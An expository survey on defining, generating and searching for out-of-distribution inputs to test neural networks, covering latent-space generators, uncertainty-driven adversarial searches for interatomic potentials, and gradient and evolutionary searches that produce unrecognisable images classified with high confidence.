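# Generating and searching for out-of-distribution inputs to test neural networks

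## What it means for an input to lie outside the training distribution

An out-of-distribution input is one that the source of a neural network's training data would produce very rarely or never. For a network trained to sort photographs of animals into ten species, a photograph of a car is such an input. The network scores each species and returns the one with the highest score, so it will label the car as an animal, perhaps as a horse with a probability of 95%. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with a similar example, in which users upload selfies to a food classifier.

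Engineers usually test a network on data they held back from the same source as the training data. This measures how often the network errs on similar inputs, but gives little information about how it behaves on different ones. Researchers therefore also create unusual inputs, by search or with generative models, and record how the network responds.

A classifier with ten classes, none of them cars, will often score one class well above the rest when shown a picture of a car, because it has learned only what separates its own classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an aeroplane. If the aeroplane happens to have the features that tell cats from dogs, the network may label it with confidence, though it looks like neither. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) gives a geometric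 explanation. A classifier's confidence grows with distance from the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, and an input unlike anything in the data can lie far from that surface.

### Distribution, support and density

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training data are assumed to come from. For photographs, it idealises a messy process involving cameras, photographers and the people who collected the files. Its density at an input x, written p(x), is the probability per unit of volume around x. The distribution's support is the region where it puts any probability at all.

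The definition at the top says "very rarely or never" because "never" alone would count only inputs outside the distribution's support. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) comes close to that simpler definition, counting every input outside the in-distribution region. But nobody knows the support of a distribution of photographs, because we have only thousands or millions of samples from it. Sensor noise also gives every pattern of pixels some tiny chance of occurring, so the support is the whole input space and no input lies outside it.

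"Very rarely" suggests low density, but that criterion also has problems. As Li and colleagues point out, p(x) depends on the coordinates used for x, so measuring brightness on a logarithmic scale can change how images rank by density. Low density may also mean only that an input is rare. An albino deer is unusual among wildlife photographs but still comes from the same source as the rest.

Other researchers compare whole distributions. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), test data are out-of-distribution whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from that of the training data. This definition suits data sets, but it cannot classify a single image, and almost any two data sets differ in some way. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, call this definition ambiguous and replace it with four types of data, from transformed, related,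 complement and synthetic distributions. For single inputs, it seems best to treat being outside the distribution as a matter of degree. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) does this by grading test images by their distance from the training data.

### Three ways of being outside

An input can look unfamiliar but still have a label the model learned in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when the same pedestrians appear in different light. This is usually called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while the relation P(Y|X) between input and label stays the same. The model should still predict the correct label.

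An input can also belong to a class outside the task's set of labels, such as a car given to an animal classifier. Researchers call this semantic shift. The only good response is to decline to label the input, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.

An input can also have no meaning at all, such as television static or a string of random characters. Most classifications do not have a separate category for such inputs. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort images by whether they look like the training data and whether they have the same meaning. They call images "Shifted" if only the look differs, "Near" if only the meaning differs, and "Far" if both do. For an animal classifier, a photograph of a house number and an image of static would both count as "Far". A tester has reason to separate them, since house numbers appear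 in real photographs far more often than static does.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) stresses that appearance and label can vary independently. For example, a system may encounter an unfamiliar class, such as bicycles, in daylight, or familiar classes at night. Whether something counts as part of the appearance or as the label depends on the task. Beach and snow are backgrounds in most image collections but labels in the large collection ImageNet-21K. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers use "out-of-distribution" only for new classes, while others also include changes of style.

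### Four hard cases

Noise images are the easiest inputs to place outside the training distribution, but a network can still classify them with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a small classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class a mean probability of 91%. They attribute this to the softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. With ten classes, one score 4.5 above nine equal ones is enough to produce that probability, since e^4.5 is about 90 and 90/(90 + 9) is 91%. The top probability still helps distinguish digits from noise, since a real digit got a higher one than a noise image about nine times in ten.

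A pencil sketch of a dog differs from a photo classifier's training images only in appearance, since anyone can still recognize the animal. Whether the sketch lies outside the training distribution depends on where those images came from. If the engineers collected them from the open web, they probably included a few sketches, so the drawing would be rare but still within the distribution.

A prompt that repeats the word "transom" 1,700 times and ends with a question mark is bizarre as a whole, even though each part of it is familiar to a language model. A person reading it cannot say what a correct reply would be. Still, we can't be certain that it lies outside the support of the training distribution, because web text includes all kinds of junk.

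A text can be new without lying outside the training distribution. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10^80 sequences of 20 words, so practically every paragraph anyone writes is new, and language models routinely handle new paragraphs. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the term "compositionally out-of-distribution" for a combination that never occurred in training although each of its parts did. A story about a lighthouse keeper who teaches chess to crabs may well be an example.

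When nobody can survey a model's training text, we can rarely prove that an input was absent from it. Researchers avoid this problem by building small experiments in which they control all the data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a character-level model from scratch on short stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. It then adds one typo to each of a chosen share of the words, so the amount of novelty is known. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses strings of letters and rules for changing them. One rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY, and another moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. A test is partly out-of-distribution if training included some of the rules in its chain but never the whole chain, and fully out-of-distribution if training included none of them.

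### Why the convex hull does not settle it

A geometric definition of the boundary seems sharper. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. In the plane, its edge is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points. Predicting inside the hull of the training data counts as interpolation and predicting outside it as extrapolation, and many people assume that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

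Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above roughly a hundred dimensions, practically every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training points. They start from a theorem about points spread uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of N earlier ones goes to zero as d grows, if N stays below 2^(d/2)/d. This bound is about 10^13 at d = 100, and about 10^115 for the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit. These figures give only the scale, because the theorem concerns the limit of large d. The intuition is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used this point to argue that high-dimensional data require extrapolation.

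Even if real images fill only a low-dimensional sheet within the space of pixels, new images can lie outside the convex hull of the training images if the sheet curves. A circle is one-dimensional, but each of its points lies outside the polygon spanned by any number of its other points. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. Most new images also lie outside the hull when they are represented by a network's internal features instead of pixels, unless very few features are used. Balestriero and colleagues kept a random few of the 512 features that a standard image network computes. With 10 features, 90% of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of the training images; with 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

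Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied by using different coordinates. He trained an autoencoder (a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and rebuilds it) to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of some small classifiers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, almost all test images lay inside the hull.

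Both results can be true, because a nonlinear change of coordinates does not preserve hulls. The same images can be inside the hull in one description and outside it in another, so the result depends at least as much on the description as on the images. In pixel space, an ordinary test photograph and a square of static both fall outside the hull, which makes "interpolation or extrapolation" a poor test of novelty. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is no guide to performance and ask for a better geometric definition. Bonnasse-Gahot's results suggest using distance to the nearest training example. When he reduced each image to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell outside the hull, and this distance predicted errors more reliably than hull membership did. His evidence comes from small networks and two simple image collections, but a search can at least control distance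 in a well-chosen space.

### Generating, detecting and perturbing

Most of the literature on out-of-distribution inputs is about detection, in which a program scores each input and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A driving system might then hand control back to the driver. Detection can fail badly. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to flag images of dogs by how far their features inside the network lay from those of the training images. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because nothing in training had required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Detection can also conflict with the goal of making a model handle unfamiliar inputs correctly. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about outlying images, its accuracy on familiar objects in altered pictures fell by over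 10%.

In generation, the tester creates an input before anyone has encountered it, to learn what the model does with it. Generation overlaps with detection because detectors need testing too. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that there are infinitely many possible out-of-distribution inputs and that the usual test sets are a fairly arbitrary selection of them, so they train a generator to produce harder inputs.

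An adversarial perturbation is a change to a real input, so small that a person hardly notices it, that an attacker chooses to alter the model's answer. The search starts from a seed x, a real input with a known label, and looks for a change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible while the size of δ stays below a small bound ε. Yang and colleagues classify adversarial examples as covariate shift, which is strictly speaking right, because no camera would produce such a pattern. The small bound ensures label preservation, which means that the changed input still deserves the label of its seed. For example, a picture of a panda with an invisible change is still a picture of a panda. Any search that allows larger changes has to establish label preservation some other way.

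### How generators turn codes into data

Testers often use a generator to search for inputs that are far from the training data but still look like pictures. The three common designs for image generators all turn random numbers into images. These numbers form a code, and the space of codes is called the latent space.

Kingma and Welling introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder maps each training image to a Gaussian distribution over the latent space, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Training maximises reconstruction quality minus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far each distribution departs from the standard Gaussian N(0, I), in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1. The penalty pulls the distributions together around the origin, so after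 training one can draw a code from N(0, I) and decode it into new data without the encoder, as *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) explains.

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator G turns a code z, drawn from N(0, I), into an image G(z). A second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. D learns to tell real images from generated ones, while G learns to lower the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) by making images that D rates as more likely to be real. A GAN gives no likelihood for an image, and because it has no encoder, finding the code for a given photograph requires a search.

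A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes an image x with Gaussian noise n, as √a·x + √(1 − a)·n, for values of a between nearly 1 (almost clean) and nearly 0 (almost pure noise), and the network learns to predict n from the mixture. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise the network predicts, over tens or hundreds of steps. If the sampler adds no fresh randomness, the starting noise determines the image and so acts as a code for it. In the basic version, this code has as many numbers as the image, but many systems shrink it by running the process in the latent space of an autoencoder.

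### The thin shell of Gaussian codes

In all three designs, the codes come from a Gaussian. In many dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian lie in a thin shell around the center, with very few near the center as there would be in one dimension. The squared length of a code with d coordinates is the sum of d squared standard normal variables, which has mean d and variance 2d. The length is therefore about √d, with a standard deviation of about 1/√2, or 0.7, whatever the value of d. In 512 dimensions, a size that some GANs use, the shell's radius is about 22.6, and 99.7% of draws have a length between 20.5 and 24.7.

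The density is nevertheless highest at the origin, about 10^111 times higher than on the shell. In practice, no draw lands near the origin, because the volume of a thin layer at radius r grows as r^511, which outweighs the difference in density. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) concludes that a lack of samples is not the same as low density. This matters when searching a latent space because the generator was trained on codes from the shell. A code near the origin or well beyond radius 25 is therefore out-of-distribution for the generator itself, and a strange image made from it may reveal more about the generator than about the model under test.

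### The further out, the more there is to find

Training constrains a network's outputs at the training points and, ideally, near them. Elsewhere, the outputs depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. There are about 10^1888 different greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, but MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, has only 60,000 training images. An unrestricted search will find inputs on which the network fails, and Hendrycks and Gimpel found such inputs without searching.

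It is much less clear whether such failures matter. A machine that reads postcodes will receive Gaussian noise only if its camera breaks, but it will receive sevens with a crossbar from people who learned to write abroad. As inputs move further from the training data, failures go from rare to plentiful, but the case for acting on them weakens. A search therefore needs some way to judge how believable the inputs it finds are, and "believable" can mean several different things.

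Plausibility is the general question of whether an input could occur in the setting of interest. Likelihood is the probability, or probability density, that a fitted model assigns to an input. It is easy to compute for some generators, but it can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. An input is valid if a competent person can confidently give it a label from the task's set, so checking validity ultimately requires asking people. An input is realistic if it looks like something people meet in actual use. A valid input can be unrealistic, such as a dog with bright green fur, and the photograph of the car is realistic even though it is invalid for the animal classifier.

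## Physical energy as a measure of plausibility: the case of molecules

Physics provides a numerical measure of plausibility for molecules, which is hard to find for photographs. Every arrangement of atoms has an energy that determines how often the arrangement occurs at a given temperature. Chemists train neural networks on such arrangements, so they can use energy to search for inputs that occur in nature but are missing from a network's training data.

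### Networks that predict energies and forces

A neural network potential takes the element and position of each atom and returns the energy of the whole arrangement. The force on an atom is the negative derivative of that energy with respect to the atom's position. A molecular dynamics simulation computes the forces, moves the atoms forward by a short time step and repeats. With time steps of half a femtosecond, a five-picosecond simulation takes 10,000 steps.

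The training data usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that can take hours for one arrangement of atoms, while the network takes milliseconds. The network's errors on held-out arrangements are small, but a long simulation will eventually reach arrangements unlike any in the training data. Wrong forces can then drive two atoms into each other or tear the molecule apart, and chemists call such a simulation unstable.

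At temperature T, the probability density of an arrangement X with energy E(X) is proportional to the Boltzmann weight, exp(−E(X)/kT). Boltzmann's constant, k, is about 8.6 × 10^−5 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, so kT is about 0.026 eV at 300 K, roughly room temperature. At that temperature, each additional 0.026 eV divides the density by e, or about 2.7. An arrangement with 1 eV more energy than another is about 6 × 10^16 times less probable at 300 K, but only about 100,000 times less probable at 1,000 K.

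The Boltzmann weight does not depend on the training set. A short simulation may never produce a molecule halfway between two stable shapes, even if a long one is certain to. That arrangement is then out-of-distribution for a network trained on the short simulation, but still plausible.

### Searching for disagreement at low energy

In *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021) turn this into a search. They first train a committee of networks. Their experiments use five networks of the same design, with different starting weights or different shares of the data. Training pushes all five towards the same answers on the data but does not force them to agree elsewhere. The uncertainty σ² for an arrangement of n atoms is the variance of each force component across the committee, averaged over all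 3n components.

Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues use forces because, in their tests on a one-dimensional problem, the variance of the predicted energies was not reliably higher outside the training data than inside.

The search objective is p(X) × σ²(X), where σ²(X) is the variance of the committee's predictions and p(X) is the Boltzmann weight computed from the committee's mean predicted energy, divided by a constant to keep the numbers manageable. Variance alone would be a bad objective because it is also high for physically impossible structures, such as atoms packed too closely together.

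Suppose the search compares two arrangements, A and B. A lies 0.05 eV above the lowest energy and has a variance of 1, while B lies 0.2 eV above it and has a variance of 100 in the same units. Leaving out the constant, A scores exp(−0.05/0.02585) × 1 ≈ 0.14 at 300 K, and B scores exp(−0.2/0.02585) × 100 ≈ 0.04. At 1,000 K, A scores about 0.56 and B about 9.8. B overtakes A at roughly 380 K. The temperature in the objective sets how far above the lowest energy the search may go, and it need not match the temperature of any real experiment.

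The search shifts a seed's atoms by small random amounts δ, then improves δ by gradient ascent. The gradient of the objective points in the direction F/kT + ∇σ²/σ², where F is the committee's mean predicted force. The first term, which weakens as the temperature rises, moves the atoms towards lower energy, and the second moves them towards configurations where the committee disagrees more.

Many searches end at nearly the same arrangement, so the method can group similar ones and keep one from each group. It can also drop arrangements whose variance is typical of the training data. It then finds the true energy and forces of the rest with an independent calculation, adds these arrangements and their values to the training set, and retrains the committee. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues call each round a generation.

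The independent calculation is necessary because label preservation has no counterpart here. Moving an atom even slightly changes the correct energy and forces.

### From a toy surface to zeolites

The first test used an energy surface with only two coordinates, E(x, y) = 10x⁴ − 10x² + 2x + 4y². The surface has two valleys, with minimum energies near −4.0 and −1.1, separated by a pass at about 0.1. All the initial data had energies below −2, so they lay in the deeper valley, and the first committee predicted only that valley. With kT set to 5, more than the energy difference between the bottom of the deeper valley and the pass, the search found the second valley within a few generations.

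Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues ran more than 100 independent trials of this experiment and compared them with random displacement of known points. Random displacement collected more data but ended with a median error two to three times higher. The median energy of its samples was about ten times higher, because displacements large enough to leave the first valley often landed far up the surrounding slopes.

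The first real molecule tested was ammonia, whose nitrogen atom can pass through the plane of the three hydrogens, like an umbrella turning inside out. The committee had to predict the energy barrier to this motion. It was initially trained on 78 arrangements of the atoms, and each generation added 30 more found by the search, with energies and forces calculated by DFT. The first generation underestimated the barrier by about 1 kcal/mol (0.04 eV), and the second was within 0.25 kcal/mol of the DFT value.

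The first generation of the committee produced no stable simulations of ammonia. By the third, 83% of simulations at 500 to 1,000 K stayed physical, compared with 63% for a committee trained on randomly displaced arrangements. These searches used a kT of 20 kcal/mol, which corresponds to about 10,000 K. Raising an arrangement's energy by 100 kcal/mol then still leaves it with 0.7% of its weight, so the energy term excludes only extreme cases. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues chose this value so that the uncertainty would limit the search. In later generations, when the committee already predicted the low-energy region well, the searches found arrangements with steadily higher energies.

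The method at first worked poorly on alanine dipeptide, a flexible molecule of 22 atoms. The molecule's interesting motions are rotations about two bonds, which move many atoms together. When Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues let the search shift each atom separately, it found structures with nearly the same two angles as the ones it started from. Adding these structures enlarged the training set by about 20% but did not make simulations more stable. Searching over the two angles directly worked much better, and after seven generations, simulations from many starting shapes stayed stable for longer. Simulations still failed near one pair of angles, where atoms crowd together, because the team had discarded structures with extremely high energy. This success is also weaker evidence about quantum chemistry than the ammonia result, since the energies came from a classical force field, a set of simple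 formulas for bonds and charges.

The largest test involved organic molecules inside zeolites, which are porous crystals. Networks trained on more than 17,000 DFT calculations gave unstable simulations in 23% of cases. Adding 4,879 frames from the networks' own simulations to the training data cut this to 8%. Adding 543 arrangements from the search cut it to 3%, with only a ninth as many new calculations. The comparison is not quite even, because the searched data was used to train a committee of five networks rather than a single network. Using a committee without new data had already reduced failures from 23% to 20%.

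*Learning a reactive potential for silica-water through uncertainty attribution* applies the same search to water reacting with silica. It also calculates how much each atom contributes to the disagreement, which helps when only a small part of a large system is unfamiliar.

### Biased simulations and chosen errors

Another way to use disagreement is to build it into the simulation. Kulichenko and colleagues added a term to the energy that steers the atoms towards arrangements on which a committee disagrees (reviewed by Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026, in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials*). They tested it on acetylacetone, in which a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another. Half a nanosecond of biased simulation at 350 K produced 90 jumps. Ordinary simulation produced none at that temperature and 48 at 620 K. Heat also distorts the rest of the molecule, and *A practical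 guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) recommends a bias partly to avoid these needless distortions.

Using a committee of networks multiplies the computation needed for every step, so *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables* (2024) steers the simulation by the uncertainty of a single network. *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) extended the bias to the stress on the simulated material, so the search can also change the size and shape of a crystal's repeating cell.

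All these methods maximise uncertainty, balanced against energy. In *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025) instead search for a chosen amount of uncertainty. A committee's spread, σ, usually understates its real error, so they fit a correction, a·σ^b, on arrangements with known answers. The search then minimises the squared difference between the corrected uncertainty and the target. For liquid water, the real force errors were close to the target up to about 200 meV per ångström. Without the correction, they were about twice the target.

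Plausibility comes from the seeds, which are frames of ordinary simulations, and from keeping the target moderate, since this objective contains no Boltzmann weight. Cezar and colleagues trained potentials starting from one arrangement of liquid water. With one network design, the potentials were all stable for two nanoseconds after about 80 training arrangements. With an older design, this took 220 to 350.

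In *Stein Kernelized Molecular Dynamics for Active Learning of Interatomic Potentials*, Zou, Birks and colleagues (2026) object that biased simulations no longer sample from the Boltzmann distribution, so the configurations they find may not represent the material's actual behaviour. Their method simulates several copies of the system, pulling each towards low energy and pushing it away from copies that resemble it. In the limit of infinitely many copies and infinitely small steps, the Boltzmann distribution is still a stationary state of the process, meaning that copies that start in that distribution stay in it.

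The method's advantage varied in practice. On alanine dipeptide, it reached lower errors than every alternative tested. On a silicon surface, its best version had a final error of 0.025 J/m² relative to DFT for the energy of a surface rearrangement, compared with 0.042 for plain simulation at 700 K and 0.087 for a committee-style method. Each of these three figures comes from two or three trials.

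Choosing training data for variety without regard to energy can make a model less accurate near equilibrium. *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) collects atomic arrangements that differ as much as possible from one another. With 800 training examples, the energy error on held-out data was 2.9 to 10.1 times lower than with random frames from simulations. For carbon, however, the predicted forces and stresses were less accurate than with random frames on a separate test set of mostly near-equilibrium arrangements, probably because the varied training set contained too many distorted structures.

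### The networks under test also supply the energy

This use of the Boltzmann weight is somewhat circular because the energy in it is the committee's prediction. The models under test therefore help determine which inputs count as plausible, and they do so where their predictions are least reliable. At 300 K, predicting an energy 0.5 eV too low inflates the weight about 250 million times. With kT at 20 kcal/mol, the same error less than doubles it. This is a reason to use a high temperature, but at that temperature the weight also rules out very little.

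Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues encountered this problem in the original work, on a one-dimensional version of the double well. The second and third generations predicted negative energies far outside the two valleys, where the true energy is enormous, so the objective could grow without bound in that direction. A fixed limit on the number of steps kept the search from diverging.

Kang and colleagues found a similar fault in potentials with excellent test scores. Chepkasov and colleagues report that, of 112 materials, about 9% showed qualitatively wrong behaviour in rare events. For the compound AgGaSe₂, the network's energy surface had a "fictitious minimum", a stable arrangement that does not exist. A search weighted by predicted energy would treat that arrangement as highly plausible.

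An independent calculation determines the real energy of each arrangement before it enters the training set. If the committee has wrongly predicted a low energy for a crushed or fictitious arrangement, this calculation exposes the error. Adding the arrangement to the data then corrects the prediction, so a bad find takes one calculation to check and is still somewhat useful. Kang and colleagues corrected their potentials with about 300 additional DFT calculations.

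This reply answers only half of the objection, because the calculation checks only what the search proposes. If all the networks agree on a wrong answer, the variance is low and the search misses the error. Kang and colleagues also saw the opposite fault in copper iodide, where the potential lacked a defect state that forms spontaneously in the real material.

Committee members seem to agree on wrong answers fairly often. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) compressed and stretched several forms of carbon far beyond the training data. At first the committee's uncertainty rose more slowly than the error, and then it levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. *Proof-Carrying Materials* (2026) measured uncertainty differently, by slightly perturbing the structures of 200 materials, and compared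 it with failures that depend on chemical composition. The correlation was 0.039, indistinguishable from zero. A potential's estimated uncertainty can thus be low even when its predictions are wrong for a whole family of compounds.

Tests that do not rely on the model's uncertainty can find some of the errors that uncertainty misses. *MLIP Detective* (Okuno, Charoenphakdee et al., 2026) presents an automated system that proposes ways in which a potential might violate physical expectations, tests them in simulations that need little compute, and passes the most suspicious cases to human experts. The system found that MACE-MPA-0, a potential meant to cover many kinds of material, predicted a higher energy for some molecules containing oxygen or fluorine when they rested on a surface than when they were separated from it. Comparison with other potentials suggested that the fault came from the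 training data.

### What energy supplies

Energy gives a plausibility score to every arrangement of atoms, including those not in any data set. A score based on the true energy does not depend on a model fitted to the data, but a fast search has to use predicted energy instead.

Physical energy also provides a scale for deciding how unlikely is too unlikely, because it can be compared with kT. The comparison must allow for the molecule's size. Near its lowest energy, a molecule's Boltzmann distribution is roughly Gaussian, so a warm molecule, like a generator's Gaussian code, is almost never at the point of highest density. In the classical approximation, each vibration holds kT/2 of potential energy on average. Alanine dipeptide has 60 vibrations, so at 300 K it typically sits about 0.78 eV, or 18 kcal/mol, above its minimum. This is normal for the whole molecule, though the same energy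 in a single vibration would be extremely unlikely. The uncertainty also has physical units, and *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) points out that this makes thresholds interpretable.

Finally, the calculation that gives the true energy also gives the true forces, so it provides correct answers independently of the network under test. DFT is an approximation and sometimes disagrees with experiment, but its errors do not come from that network. No comparable calculation gives the correct label for an arbitrary image. In energy-based models of images, "energy" is a score that a network has learned from data, not a physical quantity.

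## Gradient search and sampling in the raw input space

The simplest searches over images use only the model under test. They can change every pixel value, and they follow the model's gradients towards a chosen output without any constraint to keep the image plausible. A search for plausible images needs to get that constraint from another source, because no physical energy ranks images by how often they occur.

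### Gradient ascent on a class score

In training, the images stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the network's weights. Gradient ascent on the input keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies the derivatives during training, also gives the derivative of a class score z(x) with respect to each pixel. If g_i is that derivative for pixel i, then for a small change δ

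z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Σ g_i δ_i.

If no pixel may change by more than ε, each term of the sum is largest when δ_i is +ε for positive g_i and −ε for negative g_i, and the score rises by ε Σ|g_i|. If the limit applies to the overall length of δ instead, the best change is proportional to the gradient. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the search takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats, resetting any pixel that leaves the permitted range.

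In a linear classifier, many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose the classifier has two classes and 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small handwritten digit, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and the starting image has a score of 0, so each class has a probability of 0.50. Moving each pixel by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.005 per pixel, or 3.92 in all, which raises the probability of one class to 1/(1 + e^−3.92) ≈ 0.98. Moving each pixel by 0.05 in a random direction would typically change the score by only 0.14 (0.005 × √784), because most of the contributions cancel. Following the gradient therefore changes the score 28 times as much as a typical random change, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

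With a small ε, the result is an adversarial perturbation and the seed remains visible, but without that limit the search moves far from the seed. If the starting image in the linear example is a uniform grey of 0.5, pushing every pixel to black or white raises the score by 39.2 and brings the probability to within about 10^−17 of 1. The final image shows only the sign of each weight, in black or white.

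With many classes, it matters whether the search raises a class's score z_c or its probability p_c. The gradient of p_c is p_c(∇z_c − Σ_k p_k∇z_k). The factor p_c is nearly zero if the network initially gives class c almost no probability, so the search may make no progress. The bracket subtracts the probability-weighted average of all the score gradients, so a feature that raises the scores of all likely classes equally contributes nothing. A search that raises the probability of "Dalmatian" among dog breeds therefore gains more from adding black spots than from adding legs, which the other breeds also have.

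All of this requires inputs that can change by small amounts. Words cannot, so gradient search over text has to work around that.

### Activation maximisation and its need for a prior

Activation maximisation applies the same procedure to any unit in a network. The researcher picks a neuron and searches for the image x that maximises its activation a(x), hoping to see what the neuron responds to. If the neuron is linear, with a(x) = w·x, and the objective subtracts a penalty λ‖x‖² to keep the pixel values moderate, the best image is w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the neuron's weights.

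For a deep network, the result usually looks like static with hints of objects. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have nearly the same brightness, but the objective has no term that favours this. If the derivatives of two neighbouring pixels have opposite signs, the search makes one lighter and the other darker. Thousands of such changes add up to a high activation without forming a shape. One remedy is to penalise the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image slightly between steps.

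By Bayes' rule, the density of images given a class, p(x|c), is proportional to p(c|x)p(x). Finding a typical image of a class therefore means maximising log p(c|x) + log p(x), but gradient ascent on the class probability uses only the first term. Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues included both parts in their search for molecular arrangements, with the Boltzmann weight as p(X). For images, a smoothness penalty is a crude substitute for log p(x). The penalty ‖x‖² is cruder still, because shuffling all the pixels of a photograph does not change the penalty.

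In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested how much difference a penalty makes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) had used the squared penalty to produce images with recognisable dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, but had not reported how confidently the network classified them. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with some changes, starting from the average training image plus a little noise. They produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Adding a penalty made the images easier to recognise and lowered the confidence slightly.

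A strong prior makes the pictures clearer but weaker as evidence about the model. If the prior favours smooth shapes or realistic fur, some of the smoothness or fur in the result comes from the prior. Testers have a reason to keep the prior weak when they want to know what the network has learned, and to strengthen it when they want plausible test images.

### Unrecognisable images with high confidence

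Nguyen and colleagues made most of their images with an evolutionary search, which needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. They tested two networks well known at the time. LeNet, trained on the MNIST digits, had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, got 42.6% of test images wrong on its first guess, close to the original AlexNet's result.

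The search keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image kept for that class, it replaces that image. A mutated "baseball" image may therefore become the best "strawberry" image.

Nguyen and colleagues encoded images for the search in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel is a separate number that starts as random noise and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, using functions such as sines and Gaussians, so one mutation can alter the whole picture. This encoding tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used it to produce recognisable pictures by choosing images they liked and breeding from them.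 The researchers had hoped their own search would find some too.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

None of the digit images looked like handwriting. AlexNet was harder to fool with direct encoding, but for 45 of its classes, the search still found images that looked like noise and received at least 99% confidence. With indirect encoding, the network's median confidence was similar to its confidence on real photographs.

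The indirectly encoded images often contained features of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence usually fell a little. They inferred that the network relied more on local features than on the arrangement of whole objects. Like *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, they attributed the high confidence to distance from the decision boundary.

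Many of the images also fooled networks that the search had never used. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64% of the images evolved on either one, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance. Both copies gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6% of the images, so the most extreme scores were largely specific to one network. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, gave the same label to about a fifth of the images. Averaging three networks did not prevent fooling either, as the search still found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

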